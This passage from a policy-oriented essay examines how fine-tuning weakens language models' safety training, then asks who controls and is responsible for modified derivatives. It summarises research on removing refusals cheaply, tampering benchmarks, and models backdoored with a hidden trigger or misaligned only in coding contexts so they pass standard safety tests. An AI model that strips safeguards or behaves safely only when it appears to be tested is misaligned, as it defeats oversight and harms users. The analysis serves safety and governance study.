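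Across those models, the ones that began with better alignment tended to lose more of it (r = −0.60). This may be partly arithmetic, since a model with a high starting score can lose more points. Still, it counts against the idea that good behaviour in the original model protects against the effects of later fine-tuning.

Emergent misalignment has no settled explanation. As its title indicates, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* attributes it to too much training, in which case a modifier might avoid the problem by stopping earlier. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to see whether some runs could learn the narrow task equally well and stay better aligned, but they did not find strong examples. The two results are compatible, because less training may reduce both misalignment and how much of the task the model learns.

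Zhang and colleagues also recorded the models' activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to an output, before and after fine-tuning. The activations shifted in similar directions for the training prompts and the unrelated evaluation questions, which is what one would expect if the narrow task and the general behaviour rely on shared mechanisms. Activations from before the narrow fine-tuning also partly predicted which questions the fine-tuned model would answer badly, so some of the pattern was already present in the model that the developer released.

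Fine-tuning can damage safety behaviour in areas unrelated to the task being trained, where the damage is easy to miss. A software firm that fine-tunes a coding model will test the code the model writes, but it has no obvious reason to test whether the model has become more deceptive about other subjects.

### Deliberate removal

Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards can choose the training data and settings for that purpose, and can keep trying until it works. Deliberate fine-tuning of this kind therefore weakens trained safety behaviour more than fine-tuning for other purposes does.

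A recent case is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) that can build working cyberattacks on its own. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Researchers at Anthropic then tested the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests.

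*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports 50 runs of each technique for getting past GLM-5.3's refusals. The two techniques that left the weights alone succeeded in 64% and 92% of runs, while the 100% success rate came from a version whose weights the researchers had altered to remove its safety restrictions. GLM-5.3's refusals were therefore already weak against a determined user, and changing the weights removed what was left. Fifty successes out of 50 don't prove that the altered model never refuses, because a true success rate of about 94% could plausibly produce the same result.

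In another test, according to Vonk, GLM-5.3 originally refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the altered version still refused between 2% and 12% and did no worse on science questions. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports a figure in the same range in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*: the maker of one publicly shared version claims that it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

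Vonk notes that Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding, because it sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk adds that two of the three techniques could not be tried on Anthropic's own models through its service, which doesn't give users the access they require. That weakens the comparison between the two companies' models, but it doesn't affect the measurement of what happened to GLM-5.3.

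TamperBench, from a largely academic team, supports the general result on many more models. Seven of its nine kinds of tampering are malicious, and one of those seven leaves the weights unchanged. Hossain and colleagues counted an attempt only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than a tenth. Within this limit, at least one kind of tampering produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 for each of the 21 models. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without special defences, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90.

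The limit on lost ability is very important for interpreting these scores. Without it, Hossain and colleagues could make Qwen3-8B look very harmful, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model would comply with a dangerous request but probably give a useless answer.

Some of the 21 models are base versions, without the later rounds of instruction and safety training, so a high score for them does not mean they lost a trained constraint. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before any tampering. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3 that researchers had specially hardened, and those failed too. All 21 are small, with no more than about 8 billion parameters. In preliminary runs, two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 0.86 and 0.93 after training on harmful data, so their size did not protect them.

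### How much training it takes

Fine-tuning on very few harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 on ten harmful examples, with five passes through the data. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, and the fine-tuning cost less than $0.20. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% in five gradient steps, because all ten examples fitted into one batch. With a hundred examples, the rates were 91.8% and 80.0% respectively. OpenAI and Meta had used thousands or millions of examples to train the original safety behaviour.

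Fine-tuning on Alpaca did much less damage than fine-tuning on ten examples, even though Alpaca is a far larger dataset. The content of the examples evidently matters more than their number. The amount of training is therefore a poor indicator of how dangerous a modification is, since a long job on harmless data may change refusals less than one that takes minutes.

The number of training passes matters when the examples are less blatantly harmful. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful but still encouraged the model to obey. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 7.3% after three passes, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Llama-2's rate was 54.2% after three passes and peaked at 72.1%, so the same data and number of passes can affect two models very differently.

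Newer and larger models do not seem to need much more. The TamperBench run on Llama-3-70B-Instruct used 64 harmful examples. Vonk reports that Anthropic used about 2,200 GPU hours (hours on one of the specialised chips that run AI models) to make the altered version of GLM-5.3, at a cost of roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Even the lower figure is thousands of times what Qi and colleagues paid for their ten-example run, but GLM-5.3 is a much bigger model, and many individuals could afford $1,200.

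Developers can try to make safeguards more resistant to fine-tuning, but the best published defences have withstood only several hundred training steps in tests by outside researchers. Hossain and colleagues take this estimate from *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning laborious.

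### Training that preserves safety

Fine-tuning can increase safety as well as reduce it. Developers teach refusals by further training, and a third party can do the same. Qi and colleagues cite work by Bianchi and colleagues, who started with Llama-1, a model with no safety training, and made it safer by fine-tuning it on Alpaca mixed with examples of refusals.

The same method partly restores lost refusals or prevents some of the loss. Qi and colleagues added refusals to the 100 harmful examples that had raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 91.8%. The rate was 72.1% with ten refusals, 26.4% with 50 and 23.0% with 100. In the Alpaca run, adding 250 refusals reduced the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better. None of the mixtures returned the rate to its original level. Qi and colleagues think this is because the original safety training also used reinforcement learning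 from human feedback, a more elaborate method that adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers.

Given these numbers, a bank could reasonably include some refusals in its training data, since this takes little effort and the evidence suggests that it helps. But a good score afterwards may be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes experiments that mixed insecure code with varying proportions of helpful, honest and harmless examples. The resulting models all appeared aligned in standard tests, but gave misaligned answers when the system prompt set up a coding task. These answers became more common as the share of insecure code increased. The pattern held for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

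The good examples had apparently taught the models to behave well in the situations that standard tests cover, but the models still behaved badly in situations that resembled the insecure code. The tests therefore gave a misleading reading, like the valve indicator at Three Mile Island. This is especially bad for a firm selling a coding assistant, because the product would pass a general safety test and misbehave mainly in the setting where customers use it.

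Someone can also deliberately fine-tune a model to behave more safely in ordinary tests than it does in use. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a hidden trigger, a few words that an ordinary tester would have no reason to type. Its harmfulness rate on harmful requests was 4.2% without the trigger, close to the original model's 1.8%, and 63.3% with it.

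## When is a modifier outside the developer's control structure?

A developer can deal with a damaged derivative only if it learns of the damage and can intervene. Both depend mostly on who holds the weights.

Under Ashby's four conditions for control, the developer needs a goal, a way to act on the derivative, a model of it and a way to observe it. For a given safety constraint, a modifier is outside the developer's control structure to the extent that the developer cannot meet these conditions for the modifier's derivative.

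A modifier can be inside the developer's control structure for one constraint and outside it for another. If the bank fine-tunes its chatbot on the developer's own service, the developer can run a filter that stops the chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent, but it can't make the bank's staff check the chatbot's advice about disputed payments. The definition also depends on what the developer can do, even if it doesn't do it. A developer that logs a derivative's answers but never reads them is supervising badly, but the modifier is still inside.

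### Four arrangements

The table shows how the conditions apply to the main ways a third party can fine-tune a model. It describes what each arrangement allows developers to do, and developers differ in how much of that they do.

| Arrangement | Goal | Ability to act on the derivative | Model of the derivative | Ability to observe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Yes | Yes: it can reject the job, filter outputs or shut the derivative down | Yes, if it tests the derivative | Mostly: it can see training data, prompts and outputs, but not what customers do with the outputs |
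| Cloud host licensed by the developer | Yes | Partly: through the host and the contract | Partly: depends on what the host tests and reports | Partly: depends on what the host may share |
| Downloaded weights | Yes | Only before release | Partly: it can predict likely changes but may know nothing of a particular derivative | Only if someone publishes the derivative or reports on it |
| Derivative of a downloaded derivative | Yes, but later modifiers may not know of it | Only before release | Little: it may not know which models the derivative came from | Only if someone publishes or reports on the derivative, and its ancestry is traceable |

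The developer has the most control when fine-tuning happens on its own service. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can then detect someone stripping out a model's safeguards and revoke their access, but it can do neither with open weights. Detection isn't guaranteed, though. Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune a model with a hidden trigger, and the model behaved almost normally until a prompt contained the trigger.

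When a model is fine-tuned at a licensed cloud host, the developer sends instructions and receives information through the host. A developer that learns of a dangerous derivative can ask the host to shut it down, and may be able to withdraw the licence if the host refuses. But it may never learn of the derivative, because the host may have promised its customers to keep their data private.

Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer has no direct way to stop a copy from running. The developer can still fine-tune its own copy to see what others might produce, and it can examine any published derivative.

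The original developer's control is weakest when one modifier builds on another's work. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, traced about a million links between parent models and derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They started from 1,916 models that carried restrictions on harmful or unethical use, and checked how many of their descendants still showed evidence of any such restriction. The share halved with every 1.31 steps of modification. At that rate, about 59% of derivatives would still show evidence of a restriction after one step and about 20% after three.

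Xu and colleagues also found that the public record was good enough to settle which restrictions applied for 38% of derivatives after one step and only 9% after seven, although the share rose above half at some points in between. Both measures concern licence records, not behaviour, so a derivative could keep its refusals and lose its licence records, or the reverse. They show that a developer can still have a goal for its model that later modifiers have no way of learning.

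Even if all four of Ashby's conditions are necessary, control can be a matter of degree, because a developer can meet a condition partly or late. A developer that can shut a derivative down but can't see its outputs can still act when a customer complains, so it has some control, though less than if it had its own logs. If a condition fails completely, the developer has no control. For example, it can't act on a private copy of downloaded weights, so it doesn't control that copy.

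### What a developer can observe

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects views on what makes AI systems hard to monitor once people are using them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on three workshops, with over 250 participants in total, and a review of 87 papers.

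Rao and colleagues list the downstream effects of open-weight models as a barrier to monitoring. One workshop participant described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract." Often no central organisation can monitor how people use them, and reviewing their use takes continuing effort. Another participant said that models fine-tuned by downstream users can produce child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations do not monitor for this.

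The report also gives reasons to doubt that developers see much of what happens on hosted services. Developers, hosts and other providers each have only part of the information. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and privacy commitments to business customers may also prevent sharing. A developer often doesn't know how people use its model unless the deployer monitors use and shares what it finds, and companies have little incentive to report incidents. If a licensed host shares nothing, the developer may know as little about a derivative as if the customer had downloaded the weights, though it can still try to have the derivative shut down.

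NIST AI 800-4 surveys opinion and research. It imposes no rules and does not estimate how often these barriers cause someone to miss a dangerous derivative. Rao and colleagues do not settle who should do the monitoring.

### Development work by operators

Third-party fine-tuning blurs Leveson's division between development and operation. A bank that fine-tunes a chatbot is the developer's customer and will operate the finished product, but it also does development work by changing how the model behaves.

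Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model usually gets much less than the hazard analyses and design reasons that Leveson wants maintainers to have. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, the documentation page that accompanies the weights, and about three quarters included some safety-specific information.

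Much of this information had little practical use. The cards often warned that a model might generate harmful content without explaining how the developer had tested it, what failures it had found or which conditions weakened the safeguards. They also rarely disclosed in any standard way whether other models had supplied training data or feedback, so a modifier could not tell where a model's refusals came from. More popular models did not have better documentation. Chae and colleagues compared the cards partly by counting safety-related keywords, which is a crude measure, and some developers publish fuller reports elsewhere. Still, a modifier who relies on the card will often lack the information most relevant to fine-tuning, namely which safeguards are likely to break. The bank, for example, would want to know that harmless training tends to weaken refusals about fraud, among others.

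The same problem arises further down the chain, where the modifier takes the developer's role for organisations that use the modified model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes organisations that take fine-tuned models from public sites without repeating the original safety training. They must decide whether to deploy, block or patch these models based on only a partial record of how the supplier made them.

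People have long modified software that others wrote, and they can compare two versions of the source code to see which lines changed. Someone who fine-tunes a model can compare its weights before and after, but can't tell from the many small numerical differences that the model has, for example, stopped refusing to write scam emails. The modifier therefore depends more on the original developer's documentation and on tests.

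Leveson, following Leplat, uses the term "boundary areas" for places where responsibility for control is unclear. Leplat found that accidents at an iron and steel plant were frequent where the blast furnace department met the transport department. A signal for informing transport workers about the furnace had broken, and neither department repaired it because each was waiting for the other to do so. A developer and a modifier can make the same mistake with safety tests if the developer expects the modifier to test the derivative model and the modifier trusts the developer's earlier results.

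Leveson also cites Faverge's suggestion that such problems get worse as more levels of management separate the workers from a common manager. Somebody was presumably in charge of both departments at the steel plant, but there may be no common controller when a developer in China publishes a model and a software firm in France fine-tunes it.

### Corrections that do not reach derivatives

The developer's test results apply to the model it released, and a derivative may behave differently from its first day of use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* adds that nobody is in place to evaluate open-weight derivatives before people use them, and that the gap between the tested model and the models in use widens with each generation. This is plausible but not inevitable, since a later modifier could restore refusals that earlier changes removed.

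A developer could narrow the gap by testing modified versions of its model before release, but few seem to do enough of this testing. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) proposes four criteria for evaluating open-weight models, arguing that existing practices mostly assume closed weights. Of the 37 families of open-weight models it reviews, released between 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four criteria and most met none.

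A developer can fix a fault found after release much more reliably in a closed model than in an open-weight one. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), nobody can roll back every copy of a published model or ensure that every copy receives safety updates.

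Correcting a derivative is harder than replacing an ordinary copy. If the original weights are w₀ and the modifier's training added a change d, the derivative is w₀ + d. The developer then releases a corrected model, w₀ + c. A modifier who wants the correction without losing the customisation has two main options. The first is to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model, which costs money and may damage the correction just as fine-tuning damages other safety training. The second is to add both changes to the original weights, giving w₀ + c + d. This costs little but, as with merging, neither change is certain to have its intended effect. Both options require new tests, and a modifier whose product already seems to work has little reason to run them.

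Corrections often spread more easily in conventional software. A program that depends on another package usually refers to it by name, so it can pick up a fix with the next update. A derivative model is an altered copy of its parent and does not update when the parent does. Xu and colleagues found a related difference in licences. Restrictions weakened over the first few links between Python packages but did not collapse further down the chain, as they did for AI models. Because this comparison concerns licences, it only suggests that corrections would follow the same pattern.

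Researchers have proposed small patches that would be easier to distribute than a new model. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a short block of trained numbers that goes in front of the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged. The vendor trains the patch on a particular released model, so a modifier would need to check that it also works on a derivative. *Safety Direction Adapter* offers a patch that can be applied to fine-tuned models without further training. Whoever holds a copy of the model must choose to install either patch, and someone who removed the safeguards on purpose won't do so.

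In STAMP terms, the delay before a modifier installs the developer's correction is a time lag in the control loop. With downloaded weights, this lag has no upper limit because the modifier may never install the correction. Leveson writes that a common way to deal with lags is to delegate control to lower levels, which get their information sooner. Here, the deployer is in a better position to notice a problem and act quickly.

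### Risk management without developer control

In November 2026, Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) for managing these risks. It starts from a general framework that Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab issued in July. It goes through that framework's six stages, from identifying risks to governing them, and picks out the procedures that work only if the developer still controls the model after release.

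The general framework sorts models into three zones. A green model is safe to release with standard measures, a yellow one needs stronger safeguards, and a red one needs extraordinary measures, such as restrictions on deployment. For the yellow zone, it relies on three kinds of safeguard:

- checks on users' identities
- limits on what goes into and comes out of the developer's service
- oversight of where and how people deploy the model

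All three fail for open weights, because they require users to reach the model through the developer. Rollback fails too, because a developer that decides after release that a model belongs in the red zone can no longer suspend the release. Tse and colleagues therefore look to responses from the wider ecosystem.

Tse and colleagues recommend doing much of the work before release. Developers should consider the whole range of derivatives that people might make, and judge the model by the most dangerous capabilities a well-resourced modifier could get out of it. They should also set a lower threshold for dangerous capabilities than they would for a closed model. To replace some of the lost feedback, Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring derivatives on public sites and looking for patterns of abuse on similar closed models, though they acknowledge that these methods don't replace all of it.

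Z.ai has a commercial interest in rules that let it publish weights, so the framework's account of which controls fail is more credible because it counts against the company's own product. The controls it proposes instead deserve more scepticism. The framework sets its thresholds through "holistic judgment" without a numerical test, and Tse and colleagues expect organisations to reach different conclusions about the same model. They also leave out loss-of-control risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes these worse. Excluding them may be premature for fine-tuned agents, because a developer could not shut down a misaligned agent running on somebody else's server.

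### Whether publishing the weights is a form of control

A developer that publishes a model's weights chooses how the model is released. One could argue that the developer therefore still belongs to the control structure and has not lost control of the derivatives in the way that a driver loses control of a car.

The modifier is outside the developer's own control structure because the developer cannot observe or act on the derivative model. The developer is still part of the control structure of the whole system, which includes everyone whose decisions constrain the derivative. It chose the training data, trained the refusals and decided to release the weights, and someone investigating an accident should examine all of those decisions.

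Open-loop control is control without feedback. A simple toaster's timer, for example, runs for two minutes however brown the bread is. Leveson mentions open-loop strategies as a possible way to cope with delays. They work well when the controller can predict how the process will behave, but a developer often can't predict what fine-tuning will do, since even a different random seed can change the result. Safety training released with the weights is therefore a weak control over models fine-tuned from them.

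After publishing a model's weights, the developer still has one source of feedback, the derivatives that people share. It can use what it learns from them to train its next model differently, but this doesn't change existing copies of the old one. A developer whose weights were stolen would have much the same feedback and no less control, though one that chose to publish may be more responsible for what follows.

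### Whether openness adds other controllers

The four-condition test covers only the developer, so it may understate how much control there is over open-weight models. Tse and colleagues point out that open weights allow researchers, regulators and civil society groups to check a developer's claims independently. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, whose release enabled independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Anthropic's tests of an altered GLM-5.3 also required access to the weights.

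Outsiders who study open-weight models help find flaws, but they have little power to act on them. A researcher can publish a flaw, and each operator then decides what to do about it. Outsiders also study closed models, although with less access. They found the fault in GPT-4o, and OpenAI could then fix it for everyone who used its service.

A local operator, such as a hospital that runs a derivative on its own servers, may meet all four of Ashby's conditions. It can set its own constraints, test the derivative, log its answers, and go back to an earlier file. It also knows more about its patients and staff than a distant developer would, so it may be the better controller of its own copy. But it needs people with the right skills, and it may have to work out the hazards for itself if the model card is vague. Tse and colleagues likewise warn that the safety benefits of openness depend on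 whether the people involved have the skills and coordination to act on what they find.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access would, on its own, move the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. It compares open weights to encryption, which spreads as easily as any other digital file, and contrasts them with centrifuges. If this is right, we can learn little about the people who would go elsewhere from a closed developer's control over its own customers. But the argument is about the effects of restricting access, and it does not give a developer control over copies people have already downloaded. The paper proposes putting controls in the hardware that models run on.

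Releasing a model openly gives much of the control over it to whoever holds a copy, which helps when that person wants to enforce the safety constraints. A fraudster running a private derivative can also observe, test and change it at will, and may control it as well as a hospital controls its own, but for a different purpose.

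## Who is responsible for a modified model's behaviour?

Suppose the small software firm's customer-service training makes the model less likely to refuse requests for help with fraud, and nobody at the firm notices. The airline installs the modified model on its help page, and a visitor gets it to write a convincing scam email. People could hold the developer, the firm, the model-sharing site or the airline responsible, and they might all be right, because "responsible" has several meanings.

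Someone can have a safety duty, which is a duty to make sure that a constraint holds. Someone can have contributed causally to the harm by acting or failing to act. Someone can also be liable or to blame, and so have to pay compensation or face punishment or criticism.

These can fall on different parties. The firm's training caused the loss of refusals, but the airline may have given one of its managers the job of testing the help page. A contract may then require another party to pay. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of an indemnity clause between a developer and a modifier, in which one agrees to cover the other's losses. Such a clause does not change what caused the harm or whose job it was to test. *Physical AI* (2026), which covers AI systems that act in the physical world, similarly treats engineering duties such as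 tracking updates as supporting accountability but not determining legal liability.

### Why STAMP starts with duties

STAMP is mainly about safety duties. A constraint holds only if some controller enforces it, so an analyst needs to know who has that job and whether they have the authority and feedback to do it.

Leveson distrusts the search for a culprit because it lets investigators stop too early, as with the Cali crash. After the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, investigators could have stopped after blaming a maintenance worker who left out a part called a slip disk while washing pipes. But cost-cutting and political pressure had already led the company to eliminate refrigeration, postpone maintenance and cut staff, and a similar leak had occurred the year before. Leveson concludes that if the worker had fitted the disk, something else would have set off the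 accident.

Her other example is from 1994, when two American fighter aircraft shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The investigation identified 130 factors. The military court-martialled only one person, an air traffic control operator, and the court acquitted him.

An investigator who stopped at the software firm would correctly conclude that the firm should have tested its model, but would miss the developer's failure to warn about fine-tuning and the airline's failure to test what it installed. Leveson expects to find contributions at every level of a control structure. Causal contribution is therefore a poor guide to who should have a duty, because nearly everyone involved contributed.

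STAMP is compatible with blaming someone who, for example, strips out a model's refusals to sell it to fraudsters. Whether a particular person deserves punishment is a moral and legal question outside the theory's scope. Leveson counts the threat of litigation among the constraints that the upper levels of society place on companies, so an analyst can treat liability as a control and study whether it makes people enforce safety constraints. She also warns that fear of lawsuits can stifle innovation unnecessarily.

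There is a good argument for giving the duty to each of the four candidates, and two cases help to test these arguments. The first is the accidental case of the software firm and the airline. In the second, an anonymous uploader deliberately trains the refusals out of the same model and republishes it, and a fraudster downloads it. Removing safeguards deliberately is common. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically for this purpose.

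### The developer

The argument for the developer has four premises:

1. The developer knows more than anyone else about the model's safety training and is well placed to study how it breaks.
2. There are few developers and thousands of modifiers, so one precaution by a developer can protect the users of many derivatives.
3. The developer can foresee that people will fine-tune its model, and it decides whether to let them.
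4. A safety duty should go to whoever can foresee a hazard and reduce it most widely.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how responsible different groups were for addressing each of 24 AI risks. The experts answered in several rounds, and could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The typical rating for general-purpose AI developers was 4 or 5 for nearly all of the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies also rated highly. But Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a high rating could mean that developers should act, that they can, or that they cause the harm. The experts were also rating AI risks in general, and might have answered differently about a model that someone else had retrained.

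*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that the few upstream providers should not be exempt from responsibility for harms further down the chain. So many businesses depend on these providers that the providers have an outsized influence over who can build and sell AI products.

The best objection to holding the original developer responsible is that it cannot ensure how a derivative will behave, even by training the original model well. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an upstream model to meet a definition of fairness and then fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning could undo the fairness, though the downstream model then did worse on other goals. A developer that had to answer for every derivative of its open-weight model would have responsibility without authority, which Leveson regards as a flaw in a control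 structure.

The developer therefore can't have a duty to guarantee the behaviour of derivatives, but it still has a narrower duty. Before release, it has full authority over the model. It can test how common kinds of fine-tuning affect the model's refusals, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to release the weights. Williams and colleagues mention a precedent from the American food industry, where the maker of an additive must put adequate directions for use on the label so that food producers stay within safe limits, but doesn't have to supervise them.

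In the accidental case, the narrower duty would probably have helped, because a warning that harmless training tends to weaken refusals about fraud would have given the firm a reason to check. In the deliberate case, a warning is useless, and the developer can affect the outcome only by making the refusals harder to remove or by not releasing the weights.

### The modifier

The derivative differs from the model that the developer tested because of the modifier's change. The modifier also knows what data went into the fine-tuning, has the derivative before anyone else, and can decide not to release it. If whoever changes a safety-critical product should have to show that it is still safe, that duty belongs to the modifier.

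Aviation regulators already apply that last premise. In the US and the EU, a company that wants to modify a certified aircraft must obtain a supplemental type certificate. Williams and colleagues give the example of a new wing part that saves fuel. Approval of the part alone isn't enough, and the company must also test how it affects the whole aircraft. Regulators require less for minor changes and may treat a very large one as a new aircraft design.

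However, more parties modify AI models than modify aircraft, and many of them know much less about what they are changing. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Williams and colleagues point out that a modifier may know only partly how the developer built the model, and may weaken its safeguards without realising.

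However, a modifier can detect a loss of refusals without knowing how the developer trained the model to refuse. The software firm could put the same few hundred harmful requests to the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers. This wouldn't catch everything, since some fine-tuned models behave well in standard tests and badly in use, but it would have a good chance of catching the loss in the accidental case. A small firm could meet a duty to make this comparison, and regulators could ask for more when the change is larger or the use more dangerous.

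The deliberate case is different because the anonymous uploader already knows the refusals are gone. A safety duty only works if the person who has it is willing to carry it out, and the uploader isn't. Blame and punishment fit the uploader better than anyone except the fraudster, but someone has to find the uploader first.

### The host

A model stripped of its safeguards does the most damage when many people can get it, and most of them will get it from a public hosting site. The developer has no power over the copy, and the uploader doesn't want to stop sharing it, but the host can remove the file. If anyone ought to limit the model's spread, the host is the obvious candidate.

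Tse and colleagues report that ordinary users rarely have the skill to strip the safeguards from a frontier model and usually rely on a professional team that does the work and publishes the result. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call removing such models from hosting sites "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users". The EU's rules on chemicals that can be used to make bombs are a precedent for requiring distributors to help prevent misuse. Suppliers must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious transactions.

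Hosts can reply that they did not make the change and cannot inspect every model. Hugging Face had over 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote. Bengio and colleagues note that even after a host removes a model, a motivated person can still get a copy if someone has stored it or uploaded it elsewhere. A fraudster and a safety researcher may also use the same file, and the host can't easily tell them apart.

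These are good reasons not to make a host guarantee every file, but it should still act on what it can see. Some uploaders advertise that they have removed a model's refusals. A host can find those pages with a text search, starting with the most downloaded models. A barrier that stops only casual users is still worth having, because they far outnumber determined criminals.

In the accidental case, the problem is much harder for the host to detect. The firm accurately describes its derivative as a customer-service model, and nothing on the page suggests anything is wrong, so the host would have to test the model. A company that runs the derivative on its own machines could also examine the model's answers, so it can reasonably have a heavier duty than a site that only stores the file.

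### The deployer

In STAMP, safety is a property of a whole system, and the deployer assembles that system. The deployer chooses the use, knows who the users are, and can add filters, require human approval or switch the product off. It therefore has the knowledge and control needed to enforce constraints on that use. So the airline should make sure that its help page doesn't write scam emails, however the model was changed before deployment.

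But deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes. The airline may not know why the model has stopped refusing, and may be unable to repair it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that recording a company as the owner of a deployed system does not in itself make the company responsible for layers it cannot control. On this view, a duty on the airline would let the developer and the firm pass their own problems on to the airline.

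The reply is that the airline can control the product without controlling the weights. It can test its own help page with harmful requests, and it can refuse to install a model whose supplier won't say how they tested it. It can reject a model without knowing why it fails. The firm and the developer still have their own duties, because the airline's tests may miss a fault that they could have found more easily.

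In the deliberate case, the fraudster deploys the model, and giving the fraudster a safety duty would achieve nothing.

In the accidental case, all four parties could do something useful, each using knowledge the others lack. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* similarly concludes that, in AI supply chains generally, putting the full burden on one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. In the deliberate case, only the developer and the host are both able and likely to perform a safety duty, and the developer must do so before releasing the weights.

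### Three options for policymakers

Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, consider how EU and UK policymakers might divide these duties. They assume governments will regulate the developers of foundation models (models that people can adapt to many tasks) and ask what to do about those who modify these models. They set out three options, which governments could combine.

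Governments could regulate modifiers directly. They might require modifiers to register, update the model's documentation, test the derivative or report incidents. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the developer. But the rules would cover a much larger and more varied group than developers. The cost of compliance might drive small companies out of the market, and others might ignore the rules if they thought enforcement unlikely. Williams and colleagues also worry about the quality of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. If many more companies had to write them, there might not be enough experts to help.

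The next option is to make developers manage the risk from modifications. The regulator could require them to test how fine-tuning changes the model, check who their fine-tuning customers are, or leave a margin of safety for changes that customers are likely to make. Several developers already claim to do some of this, and the regulator would have fewer companies to watch. However, the regulator might have no power over a modifier who did something dangerous. A developer could exploit this by setting up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the rules forbid the developer to do. Cautious developers might ban useful modifications or keep customers' chat logs for long periods. Many of these measures are also impractical for open-weight models, where the problem is worst.

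Finally, governments could avoid new regulation and instead clarify how tort law, the civil law on compensation for harm, applies to modifiers, or issue voluntary guidance. Tort law can deal with harms that nobody foresaw, but it applies only after harm has occurred, and the victim may struggle to prove that a developer or modifier was careless and that this caused the harm. Companies can ignore guidance, although a court might use it to decide what counts as reasonable care.

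Williams and colleagues recommend that governments publish guidance for developers and modifiers, and that any regulation of developers cover the risk from modifications. They also recommend that governments then watch for harm from modified models, and regulate modifiers only if the other measures prove inadequate.

They also sketch a rule for that last step. It would apply only to someone who modifies a model that is already under regulation. The modifier would have to register and show that the risk is acceptable in either of these situations:

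- They have significantly altered the safeguards, intentionally or knowingly.
- They have other reasons to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. The developer might have warned them, the derivative might be much more capable at tasks in high-risk fields, or the training might have used a great deal of computing power.

This rule clearly covers the anonymous uploader, as long as the original model is regulated. Such a person is unlikely to register, but the rule would let a regulator act directly against conduct that Williams and colleagues note is usually only a breach of the developer's terms of use.

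The rule probably wouldn't cover the software firm, which didn't know that it had weakened the safeguards, used little computing power, and didn't make its model more capable in any dangerous field. The firm would be covered only if the developer had warned it. A modifier's legal duty would therefore depend on how candid the developer was in its documentation, and modifiers would be neither informed nor regulated if the developer said nothing about fine-tuning. A government that adopted the rule should also require developers to publish such warnings.

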